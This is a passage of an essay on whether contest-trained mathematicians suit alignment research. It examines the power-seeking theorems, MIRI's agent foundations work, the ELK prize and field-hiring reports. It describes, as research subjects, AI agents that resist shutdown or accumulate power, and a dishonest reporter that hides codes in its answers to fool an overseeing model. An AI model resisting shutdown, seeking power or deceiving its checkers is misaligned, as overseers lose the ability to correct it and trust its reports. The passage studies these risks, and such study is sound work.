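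The most relevant evidence on changing fields comes from a 1989 study in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. Deep changes to the structure of the game gave the experts more trouble than they gave the novices, although the experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that a bridge expert is not an expert at the new game. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence about expertise, but someone who moves from olympiads to alignment is in much the same position.

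By that comparison, a medallist starting alignment research would have to unlearn some habits and still be ahead of a beginner. But alignment differs from olympiads much more than altered bridge differs from bridge. The altered game still had stated rules and a score, and its players knew that the rules had changed.

The participants are also a poor match. Chess masters earn their titles in competition, but not in mathematics, and the IMO contestants were still at school. The art students had no recorded contest training. No experiment compared adult olympiad medalists with similar non-medalists, and none of the participants was doing research in a preparadigmatic field.

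Researchers could come closer with an experiment that gives alignment newcomers, with and without contest records, the same set of puzzling model outputs and a week to propose questions about them. Experienced researchers could then rate the questions without knowing who wrote them, as the artists and critics did with the drawings. The organisers would first need to check whether the raters agreed. If they didn't, the experiment couldn't rank the newcomers, but it would still be a useful measure of how far the field is from agreeing on what a good problem looks like.

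## Cases where alignment mathematics outran the systems it described

The experiments on students and chess players can't show whether habits learned from solving set problems have harmed alignment research. Contestants learn to accept a problem's assumptions because a jury has already checked that they make sense. If this habit does harm in alignment, one likely form is formal overreach, which means drawing a conclusion about real systems from a theorem whose assumptions those systems do not meet. Critics have made complaints of this kind about a set of theorems on AI systems seeking power and about the agent foundations programme at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

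### One choice and four outcomes

Many alignment researchers expect an AI system with almost any goal to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics reply that the idea attributes human ambition to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021).

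A small version of their argument needs only counting. Suppose an agent makes one choice. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The agent cares only about the reward for whichever of these four outcomes it ends up with. Suppose also that the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, say as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 1/4 probability that the best policy goes left and a 3/4 probability that it goes right.

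The agent in this example doesn't fear being shut down. It usually goes right because three of the four possible outcomes keep it on. With 99 rooms on the right, it would go right 99 percent of the time.

But the answer depends on how the rewards come about. If the three rooms always had equal rewards, there would be only two numbers to compare, and the best policy would go right half the time. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for shutting down and 0 for everything else, the best policy would always go left.

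### What the theorems assume

The full theorems cover a much wider class of worlds, called finite Markov decision processes. Each has a finite list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that does at least as well as any other. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

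Turner and colleagues counted the ways to shuffle rewards among outcomes, so that their result would not depend on one way of drawing rewards. In a small example with four outcomes, shutting down and three rooms, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0. Six of these put the 10 on shutting down, and 18 put it on one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if the options after one move include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the two sets don't overlap, then at least as many shufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is a weaker guarantee than the 18 to 6 in the example. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved a stronger one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, under which three copies guarantee a ratio of at least three to one.

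Turner and colleagues got their result about shutdown by treating it as a state the agent can never leave and assuming that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Under these assumptions, staying on is optimal for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states.

It is not true by definition that the best policy keeps more options open. An appendix describes a world where one move keeps more options open than the other. When rewards are independent and uniformly random, the best policy makes the move with fewer options two times out of three, because the other move is a detour.

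The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assume that the world is finite and fully visible to the agent, that the agent acts optimally, and that shutdown is a single permanent state. They also count every shuffling of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues noted that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

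In the same discussion, Turner and colleagues also imagine developers trying to deactivate a misbehaving real-world agent. They conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally prevent this if they physically could. They then conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Because they openly label this a conjecture, it is at most a mild case of overreach. Someone who remembered only the paper's title would probably claim more than they did.

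### Whether optimal agents are worth studying

In an online exchange with Turner, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He said the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing, and someone who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts. That has no bearing on how people behave. Ngo compared an optimal policy in these small worlds to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases.

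He also objected that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the rewards used to train it. Neural networks might, for example, be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward could then produce agents that do well without seeking power.

Turner defended the theorems as a first step. Physicists joke about modelling a cow as a sphere, and he thought that someone who starts with the sphere and then adds the differences that matter does better than someone who refuses to model cows. He also argued that people can predict some things about an agent smarter than themselves. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. If people can see that most goals are easier to achieve when the agent stays switched on, a superintelligent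 agent can see it too.

Ngo replied that being simplified doesn't make a model useful. He said that some models, such as behaviourism, leave the people who study them understanding less than before, and that Turner had to show his model was useful.

Ngo was right to ask for that, but a simplified model is a legitimate place to start, as Turner argued. One way to tell whether a simplification is harmless is to remove it and see whether the result still holds. Turner and Tadepalli did this with the assumption of optimality.

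In one example, Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. The same counting works even if Pac-Man isn't maximising anything, as long as his decision rule is "retargetable", which means roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random qualifies trivially.

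So the result doesn't depend on optimality, which answers part of Ngo's objection. But an agent that picks at random has no goals, and it still ends up with fruit two times out of three. The theorem describes how often different settings lead to the larger set of outcomes, which is a much weaker claim than what most people mean by seeking power.

Turner and Tadepalli also tried to connect the result to systems that learn. They considered *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. An early learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else, whereas an algorithm that explores well can be redirected to many places. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power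 over the world. Their argument about the game is semi-formal, with some supporting proofs, but they acknowledge that extending it to the world is a guess.

The paper also lists cases where its results don't apply or aren't worrying. For instance, the AI might be aligned, or its decisions might not be retargetable. The theorem can't rule out that the AI is aligned, and the purpose of alignment research is to make that true.

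### Which rewards developers would choose

The argument no longer assumed optimality, but it still relied on counting shufflings of the reward. In a later post, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, called the assumption behind this counting "unrealistic". A developer might, for example, give Pac-Man a point for every dot he eats. Most shufflings of that reward would score one arrangement of the maze high and another low for no reason anyone could state, so no developer would write them.

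Turner studied rewards that depend on a few features of the world. Suppose an agent playing the strategy game *StarCraft II* is rewarded for the resources it holds at the end. If at least one resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather it, and needs to survive to do so. If every weight is negative, the agent gets rid of its resources and then has no reason to avoid losing. Whether most objectives lead an agent to seek power therefore depends on which weights a developer might plausibly choose.

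Restricting the rewards can also strengthen the result. In one small map, the left path leads only to triangles, while the right path leads to a circle and a star. If each final position has its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the shufflings of the rewards favour the right path. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

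The post amends the theorems without retracting them. Turner ends it by saying he thinks the ways people specify objectives are expressive enough for the results to hold in the appropriate situations. But the hard question was no longer about the proof. It was now which rewards developers will use, and no theorem can settle that.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticised the theorems on similar grounds but reached a harsher conclusion. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that they don't account for designers' choices. In his view, proving that one could shuffle any good reward function into many bad ones shows, at most, that designers should use some judgement. He also thought the theorems treat AI agents as "wise fools", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning,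 in which an agent learns from rewards.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) examines the gap between the theorems and the danger they are supposed to demonstrate. Thorstad points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Few people rob banks, and fewer still want permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power to that extreme, and a theorem about keeping options open doesn't show this.

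Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is the wrong premise to prove. He thinks it matters mainly if an AI is already pursuing something terrible, because shutdown avoidance would then explain why people couldn't turn the AI off. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as proof that AI will take over. But a system that resists shutdown for any reason is already a problem, since its developers can no longer correct their other mistakes.

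He also constructs a counterexample that he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the small example, if going left leads to ten ways of counting sheep and going right still leads to three rooms, the best policy under independent rewards goes left with probability 10/13, or about 77 percent. If the counting argument is a good guide to real agents, developers could solve the problem by adding harmless options like these.

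One reply is that a clever agent would see that counting sheep in ten ways is much like counting them in one, and would value all ten about the same. If the ten states share a single reward, the agent again has four rewards to compare, and the best policy goes left with probability 1/4. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but notes that it gives up the counting argument, because the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do once it can treat many outcomes as one.

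His remaining objection is that shuffled values have no influence on an agent that doesn't hold them. Suppose he rates helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these numbers, 18 would make one of the crimes his favourite option. But his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding.

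This is a strong argument against reading the 3/4 as a forecast, and it fits the small example, where a reward of 1 for shutting down made the shufflings irrelevant. But Thorstad also relies on the claim that a superintelligent system needs far less than perfect moral learning to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. That may be true, but it is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out. As evidence that language models understand such things, he reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A model that had only learned which answers people approve of would also refuse. The human simulator in the diamond problem raised the same difficulty.

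### Turner's verdict and the contest question

Turner has since sided with Ngo about optimal policies. In a note added to their old exchange, he called not listening to Ngo on this point "a serious error" that made his work "way less impactful". He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about the goals an AI might represent internally when it plans, "not about optimal policies for a reward function". On his website, he also calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". He still finds the theory in the 2022 paper beautiful, and he prefers that paper for explaining the concern to other machine-learning researchers because it might apply to realistic agents.

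Before the theorems, people argued about whether fear of power-seeking AI was just a human projection. The small example shows that a preference for staying on can come from counting alone, without any human-like drive. The theorems also stated their assumptions precisely enough for critics to find the weak one, which would have been harder with a purely verbal argument. Thorstad could build Dreamland only because Turner and colleagues had said exactly how they were counting.

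The dispute does resemble the worry about contests. Neither Ngo nor Thorstad claims that the proofs are wrong. They disagree with Turner about whether the assumptions describe real AI systems, which contestants never have to judge. But economists and physicists run the same risk whenever they apply a simplified model, and most of them learned to do so at university. Filan (2021), who interviewed Turner about this work, introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University, advised by Tadepalli. Graduate research explains his interest in theorems at least as well as contest training would. Without a documented contest record, the case is evidence about formal methods, not about medallists. Turner also questioned his own assumptions in public, which is the opposite of the habit that critics of contest training fear.

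### MIRI's agent foundations programme

MIRI's programme was deliberately much further from existing AI systems. Its research agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein first published in 2014, compared the problem to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every line of play. Nearly fifty years passed before a computer beat the world champion, but people at least knew what they were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could yet describe a safe and useful agent, even one with unlimited computing power. MIRI wanted to resolve that confusion before anyone built a powerful system.

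Existing theories of rational agents didn't explain several things. A real agent has to reason about a world that it is part of. It may have to decide whether to trust a successor more capable than it is. It should also let its makers correct it, even if the correction interferes with its current goal.

It is hard to design an agent that lets people correct it. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off switch. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it has a reason to get the switch pressed. If they set that value to 10, the agent is indifferent, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a colleague studied proposals for making an agent indifferent in this way and concluded that none was satisfactory.

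Another gap concerned mathematical facts that an agent hasn't had time to work out. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so it can't express doubt about whether a particular 100-digit number is prime. Yet a sensible person who hadn't checked would say that it probably isn't, because only about one in 230 numbers of that size is. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, set so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

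Many desirable properties follow from that one condition, and mathematicians can admire the result without caring about AI. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use.

### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI and collected anonymous reviews of some of MIRI's papers from academics. It came away with strong reservations and compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, but it still gave MIRI $500,000.

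In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that he doubted builders of advanced AI would use theories of this kind. He thought that training systems to learn from people was more promising. He also noted that the programme had won fewer strong advocates among thoughtful AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising, but he thought some people should pursue it. Later that year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

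Yudkowsky thinks few people can recognise good alignment work, so the lack of advocates would not surprise him, and the reviews are hard to use as evidence either way. The change of view about logical induction is more informative, because that paper solved a problem that outsiders could understand and judge. The reviewers could agree that it was good mathematics without agreeing that it would make any AI system safer.

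MIRI later gave up much of its hope for technical work, but for a different reason. In its January 2024 strategy update, it judged that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time and shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. That judgment was about alignment research in general and the time remaining, so it doesn't show that the formal approach was mistaken. Still, a programme that needs decades is a poor choice for anyone who expects to have only a few years.

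Formal overreach is a weaker criticism of this programme than of the power-seeking work. MIRI's researchers knew that nobody could run their idealised agents. They were betting that a theory of ideal agents would be useful to whoever built the first very capable systems, not predicting what a particular AI system would do. Developers built those systems by training large networks on data, and the theory has had little visible influence on how they do it.

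### Defences of the mathematics

David Manheim, in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023), argued that it was premature to write off this kind of research. He pointed out that foundational work had, years earlier, identified many of the problems that machine-learning researchers now study. For example, MIRI was analysing the off-switch problem when no AI system was capable enough to resist being turned off.

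This is a good argument for thinking ahead but a weaker one for proving theorems, because researchers had argued in words well before 2015 that AI systems would resist shutdown. The new result from the mathematics was that some natural solutions fail, such as making the agent indifferent to the switch. That is useful to know, but it would be more useful if someone had then found a solution that works.

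The title of a 2025 essay by Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, describes agent foundations as "not really math, not really science". This helps explain why reviewers could admire logical induction and still doubt the programme. Logical induction succeeded as mathematics because the theorem is true and answers a clear question. To succeed as science, it would have to explain something about agents that exist, and nobody has settled how to check whether it does. A group still looking for definitions can reasonably reply that the checking comes later, but it then needs another way to notice when a definition isn't leading to progress.

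Newer formal work stays closer to real systems. The Alignment Research Center's estimation problem is about neural networks, so anyone can measure whether an algorithm fails by doing worse than sampling. Several groups have published lists of open mathematical problems for alignment. Neither guarantees relevance, but a researcher who can test an idea on a trained network will find out much sooner if the mathematics doesn't describe the network.

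Contest training explains MIRI's programme even less well than it explains the power-seeking theorems. MIRI's researchers wrote their own questions and spent years on them without knowing whether answers existed, which is what critics say contests fail to teach. The questions came largely from logic and the philosophy of rational choice, where people had studied idealised agents for decades. A recruiter worried about repeating MIRI's experience would learn more by asking applicants how they would find out that their theory was irrelevant than by asking about their contest medals.

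## Contest-trained people and contest formats in alignment research

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers have contest records or compared their work with that of colleagues who have none. The evidence is limited to a few well-known careers, several attempts to run alignment research as a contest, and the opinions of people who hire in the field.

### Two careers

Paul Christiano, who won a silver medal for the United States at the 2008 IMO, is best known for stating problems, such as the diamond problem. His career counts against the idea that contests leave people able to solve only problems that others have stated. Earlier, in 2016, he, Jacob Steinhardt and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned vague worries into questions that machine-learning researchers could test with experiments. One concerned a cleaning robot that knocks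 over a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases. After Yudkowsky published his list of reasons for despair in 2022, Christiano replied with 27 points of disagreement.

Neel Nanda, who competed for the United Kingdom at the IMO, works on interpretability. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that a small network trained on arithmetic could memorise its examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new ones right. They called this grokking. Nanda and his colleagues studied a network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities, and that it had been building this method gradually before the sudden improvement. Others had discovered grokking, but Nanda's team decided what would count as explaining it. At about the same time, Nanda published a list of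 200 open problems in interpretability for other people to work on.

Both men have posed problems as well as solved them, so they are counterexamples to the strict claim that contest training rules out problem-finding. Two famous researchers can't show how common this is. Nanda's work on the clock also had advantages that the diamond problem lacks, since the network was tiny and the mathematics of its task was completely understood.

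### Patience and six-month grants

Tsimerman defended contests on the grounds that they teach people to keep working on a problem while stuck. Alignment researchers who have written about being stuck describe it lasting much longer than an exam session. One, who had no colleagues or funding at the time, recalled making several attempts at the hardest version of alignment, each lasting months, and burning out after each one.

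Another researcher described the opposite problem, and thought that almost all junior researchers feel pushed to produce papers for longer than they should, although one good paper helps show they can do the work. The researcher was much happier after dropping that approach, and would have dropped it sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. People with secure funding, such as doctoral students, could spend more time learning first.

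How long researchers can be patient therefore depends partly on funding. A contestant who has learned to tolerate being stuck for five hours, or even five weeks, will still have to show a funder something after six months. A staff member at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, has said that some of its participants should get a year or two to explore without that deadline. If funders paid for this, it would be easier to see whether contest-trained people can stay patient that long.

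### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

A contest could also find talented people without considering their backgrounds. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, entries to alignment's first such contest fell over four rounds from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10, with prizes of $10,000 to $20,000 a round. The prize lacked prestige and took up too much of the organisers' time.

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried again with the diamond problem. Since there might not be a solution, ARC couldn't make the prizes depend on finding one. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample published so far, even if ARC's breaker could defeat it with a new one. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish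 the idea with a counterexample, which later proposals also had to survive.

This gave a problem with no known solution something like a loose olympiad marking scheme. ARC warned that its rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. It also invited questions, however basic, and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on the right track.

In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, urged people to enter. He worried that alignment theorists could spend years on fake progress, writing down insights that merely seemed important. The game made that harder because people learned quickly from a rejected proposal that an idea had failed. Players also needed only a single plausible move, not a solution to the whole problem. He expected most of them to spend over half their time working out the rules.

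He also wrote that the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire, when ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. He thought a good recruit needed some technical background and the ability to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense. Olympiads test technical background much more than this kind of questioning, since contestants may ask what a question means but not why anyone would want it answered.

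Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. It adds that Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the board. By the end of the contest, according to the Alignment Research Center, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals therefore won money, but none won the $50,000.

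### What the judges learned

The number and quality of entries surprised the judges, and several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most proposals took approaches ARC had already considered, and the judges said they had underestimated how similar different people's ideas would be. They sorted 29 of the prizewinning entries into families, and 16 of those entries belonged to the same family.

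That family rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for instance, use the reporter's answers to guess what was going on inside the predictor. An honest reporter ought to be more useful than the human simulator, which only repeats what a watcher would believe.

The simplest way to defeat this is a reporter that hides a code in the wording of its answers. Entrants responded by allowing only short, mutually consistent answers. ARC then imagined a reporter that hid its code in answers nothing else could contradict, such as claims about what was happening on the far side of the moon. The judges regarded this as a real extra assumption about the world, so they awarded prizes to the proposals that forced them to make it.

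Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. A robber might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and do it faster on each attempt. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because what happens in the vault is nearly the same. The human simulator reports the diamond gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, so the penalty should favour the honest reporter.

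ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's internal state but greatly changes what it describes. The honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly, and the penalty could favour the dishonest reporter.

The contest drew a lot of this kind of skill into alignment in two months, but it mostly produced ideas that the people who wrote the problem had already had. They may have explored the obvious approaches well, or the sample moves in their long report may have led everyone to similar ideas. Either way, the nearly two hundred proposals advanced the problem much less than one might have hoped.

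The contest ranked people less precisely than an olympiad does. The judges said that their standards had differed somewhat between its two halves, and that they had no doubt made mistakes they didn't have time to correct. They warned that failing to win a prize didn't reliably mean an idea was worthless. The format also discouraged some people from entering. One machine-learning engineer came up with two strategies during two hours of reading but didn't submit them for fear of wasting the judges' time.

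ARC's report on the results doesn't mention hiring. One winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, though he was already working in machine learning and might have joined without the contest. Another winner, Simon Skade, later distinguished between generating ideas and judging them. That distinction fits the contest, in which entrants generated most of the ideas and ARC judged them.

The prize probably had a wider effect on newcomers. One critic of ARC's report thought the report strongly shaped how a new group of researchers saw alignment, partly because of the contest and partly because the field had so few concrete problems. The critic argued that it should therefore have explained better how its problem fit into the larger alignment problem. Solvers who arrive through a contest will tend to take its problem as given, at least at first.

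### Open problems for mathematicians

Even without judges or prize money, a list of open problems works like a contest in that one group writes the questions and another tries to answer them. MIRI made an early attempt at this when it tried to break alignment into problems that mathematicians would enjoy.

The idea has come back this year because AI has unsettled mathematicians. In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes colleagues who used to respond to warnings about AI with disbelief and now also ask what they should do. Many are considering jobs at AI companies. The mathematician mainly wanted to keep them from taking those jobs before hearing the arguments about catastrophic risk, and saw recruiting them to alignment as a bonus. The mathematician knew of only one other academic mathematician who had written about that risk, Tsimerman,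 who is now moving to OpenAI.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, used the same discussion to announce a collection of problems called Math for AI Safety. It began as a survey paper inviting mathematicians into the field. While he was writing it, the language models Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas, which he released for anyone to work on. Other participants recommended ARC, the mathematical work funded by the British research agency ARIA, and a new effort called Resolution with its own agenda.

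A mathematician who joins will have over 100 pages of questions to choose from, but it is hard to tell which of them deserve a year of work. One participant who had looked at the problems in this area thought many were either ill-defined or intractable, and another working mathematician agreed.

The complaint about difficulty comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't do. Programs are so varied that most questions about them are hopeless, and mathematicians make progress by finding special cases with enough structure. Agent foundations researchers have sought proofs about programs since the field's early days, often without restricting themselves to such cases.

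An example makes the complaint about definitions clearer. Suppose an agent is a fixed program that will turn right, and it wants to consider what would happen if it turned left. "This program turns left" is then a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Researchers want a theory of what sensibly follows. But nobody can examine an impossible object, so someone has to make a philosophical decision about which properties the theory should have. A formal version of a question can be made tractable by leaving out whatever made the question matter. Friedl and colleagues came close to this in their formal version of the diamond problem, which leaves out the mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's that all of ARC's counterexamples depend on.

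A more pessimistic participant thought that no list could work, because it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. In this view, those parts require people to work on a hard question for years and stay willing to revise even their basic concepts, and few seem inclined to do that. The participant guessed that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would still come nowhere near a solution, and suggested that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence instead. If this is right, the lists will attract people who like precisely stated questions and give them work that doesn't help.

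The participant conceded that this might be a delusion, and the argument is hard to check because its premise is that the important questions are hard to write down. A more practical question in the discussion was whether neat puzzles had ever drawn in someone who would otherwise have ignored alignment. Levine replied by announcing his collection, which had gone live that day and so had no results yet. ARC's prize is better evidence that puzzles attract people, though it also offered money.

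### What employers ask for

If a lack of problem-finding holds the field back, we might expect the people who hire researchers to say so. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd), MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others in the winter and spring of 2024, for 30 to 120 minutes each. The report sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theoretical ideas to experiments that other people can run. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from one result what to try next. Amplifiers manage and support other people's research.

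| Type of organisation | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors are the closest of the three to problem-finders, and they don't rank first anywhere. One reader of the report estimated that a new safety team at an existing organisation would need one or two amplifiers and five to ten iterators. This favours contest-trained applicants with experimental skills. It also weighs against step 3 of the case against contest skill, the claim that the main constraint on alignment is a shortage of problem-finding.

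It carries little weight, though, because an organisation that is hiring has usually chosen its problems already and wants people to work on them. Someone with a new formulation of alignment is more likely to start an organisation, as Christiano did, than to fill a vacancy at one. Employers could all be short of iterators even if the field was short of good questions. Another reader suggested taking the findings as advice for the next few months, not as a claim that alignment would never need more connectors.

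About eighteen months later, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest gain left in field-building. A contest record is weak evidence of whether someone can manage a team. MATS has since interviewed a wider range of organisations, including some that work on policy, but describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. None of this work reports how employers regard contest medals.

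Employers could learn more from a work trial than from a medal, but only if they can judge the results. That point came up in an online argument about whether to offer Terence Tao a large sum to work on alignment. One side said that the field didn't lack mathematical thinking, that people who contributed interesting ideas tended to be curious about philosophy and the big picture, and that it would be a better sign if Tao were good at political forecasting. The other side answered that the greatest mathematicians are famous for opening up new domains, and that forecasting consists largely of combining data and expert opinion. Someone else cited Tao's blog post on the mathematics of sailing as evidence that he can model messy phenomena.

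The sceptic had assumed that any offer would come with a trial project. The other side found this absurd, because nobody has yet aligned a highly general AI system and so no existing group could decide that Tao wasn't a good fit. The sceptic then accepted that mathematical genius might go together with talent for alignment, but argued that experienced alignment researchers should be able to assess a newcomer's early ideas, just as professors of English can tell whether a brilliant mathematician writes well. Both sides have a point, since alignment researchers can spot a proposal that fails, as ARC's judges did throughout their contest, but recognising which unfamiliar idea will matter in ten years is much harder.

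### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth gave a gloomier account of the field in December 2024. He argued that most alignment researchers had ended up streetlighting, like the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, and he offered two mechanisms to explain how this happened.

The first is a selection effect. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, have similar backgrounds. Alice spends a few months on the diamond problem, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and produces some small results. He and his funders believe he is making progress, so they keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone being dishonest or foolish, because results on an easy problem are visible and their value to humanity is very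 hard to measure. Wentworth thought that AI companies chose among safety theories in a similar way, preferring whichever was most compatible with continuing what they were doing.

The second happens in a researcher's head. Carol begins to realize that tampered sensors destroy the evidence she would use to check her work. She sees no way to start, so within seconds her attention drifts to something easier, and she later finds a reason why it was worth doing.

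Alice's case is more troubling for contests than Carol's. Chen says olympiads teach people when to give up. Alice has that skill, and it leads her to leave the field. Carol might have benefited from contest training, since contestants get used to facing questions they have no idea how to start, though unlike Carol they know that a way to start exists.

Wentworth proposed recruiting people with more technical skill. He thought that the field drew mainly on student clubs at ordinary universities, whose members lacked the skill to see any way to start on the hard problems. He thought people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc tended to see one at once, and he had in mind those he had met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He stressed that they needed the skill rather than the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had also tried training people, and concluded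 that nothing replaces years of technical study.

He later explained that he had chosen physicists mainly for the many pieces of applied mathematics they know, rather than for their raw intelligence. When they meet a strange problem, it reminds them of one they have seen, and they can try to borrow its tools. His advice therefore differs from ordinary talent-spotting. An IMO medal is evidence of unusual ability and command of a fairly small set of techniques. Most medallists at eighteen have far less breadth than he wanted, though many would acquire it faster than other people.

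### Replies to Wentworth

A staff member at MATS disputed the facts about recruitment. Only about a fifth of its participants over the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, and student groups ranked much lower. MATS is only one route into alignment, but it is a large one, so the explanation based on student clubs looks weak, though the argument about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on that explanation.

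Another critic asked whether physicists make progress because of who they are or because of the kind of problem physics usually offers. Inventing a good physical theory is hard, but experiments can often show whether it works. Experiments have been of little help in string theory, and very able physicists argue over whether it deserves funding at all. On this view, moving those physicists into theoretical alignment would produce more elegant mathematics but no way to tell whether it applied to real systems. This objection applies Yudkowsky's doubt about people from fields with tight feedback loops to the kind of theoretical work that he and Wentworth value.

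One defender of theory replied that people can tell whether an abstract idea makes sense by thinking hard about it, so there is more feedback than critics admit. That is true of some ideas, such as the human simulator, which Christiano and his colleagues found by thinking alone. But it is easier to show by thinking that an idea is confused than that a coherent idea describes real AI systems, as the dispute over the power-seeking theorems demonstrated.

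Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. A commenter inferred that most of them must be wrong, and guessed that alignment had lost about as much to people persisting with the wrong problem as to streetlighting. If so, the patience that contests are supposed to build could do harm as well as good, since a very persistent researcher will take longer to drop a mistaken view of the problem.

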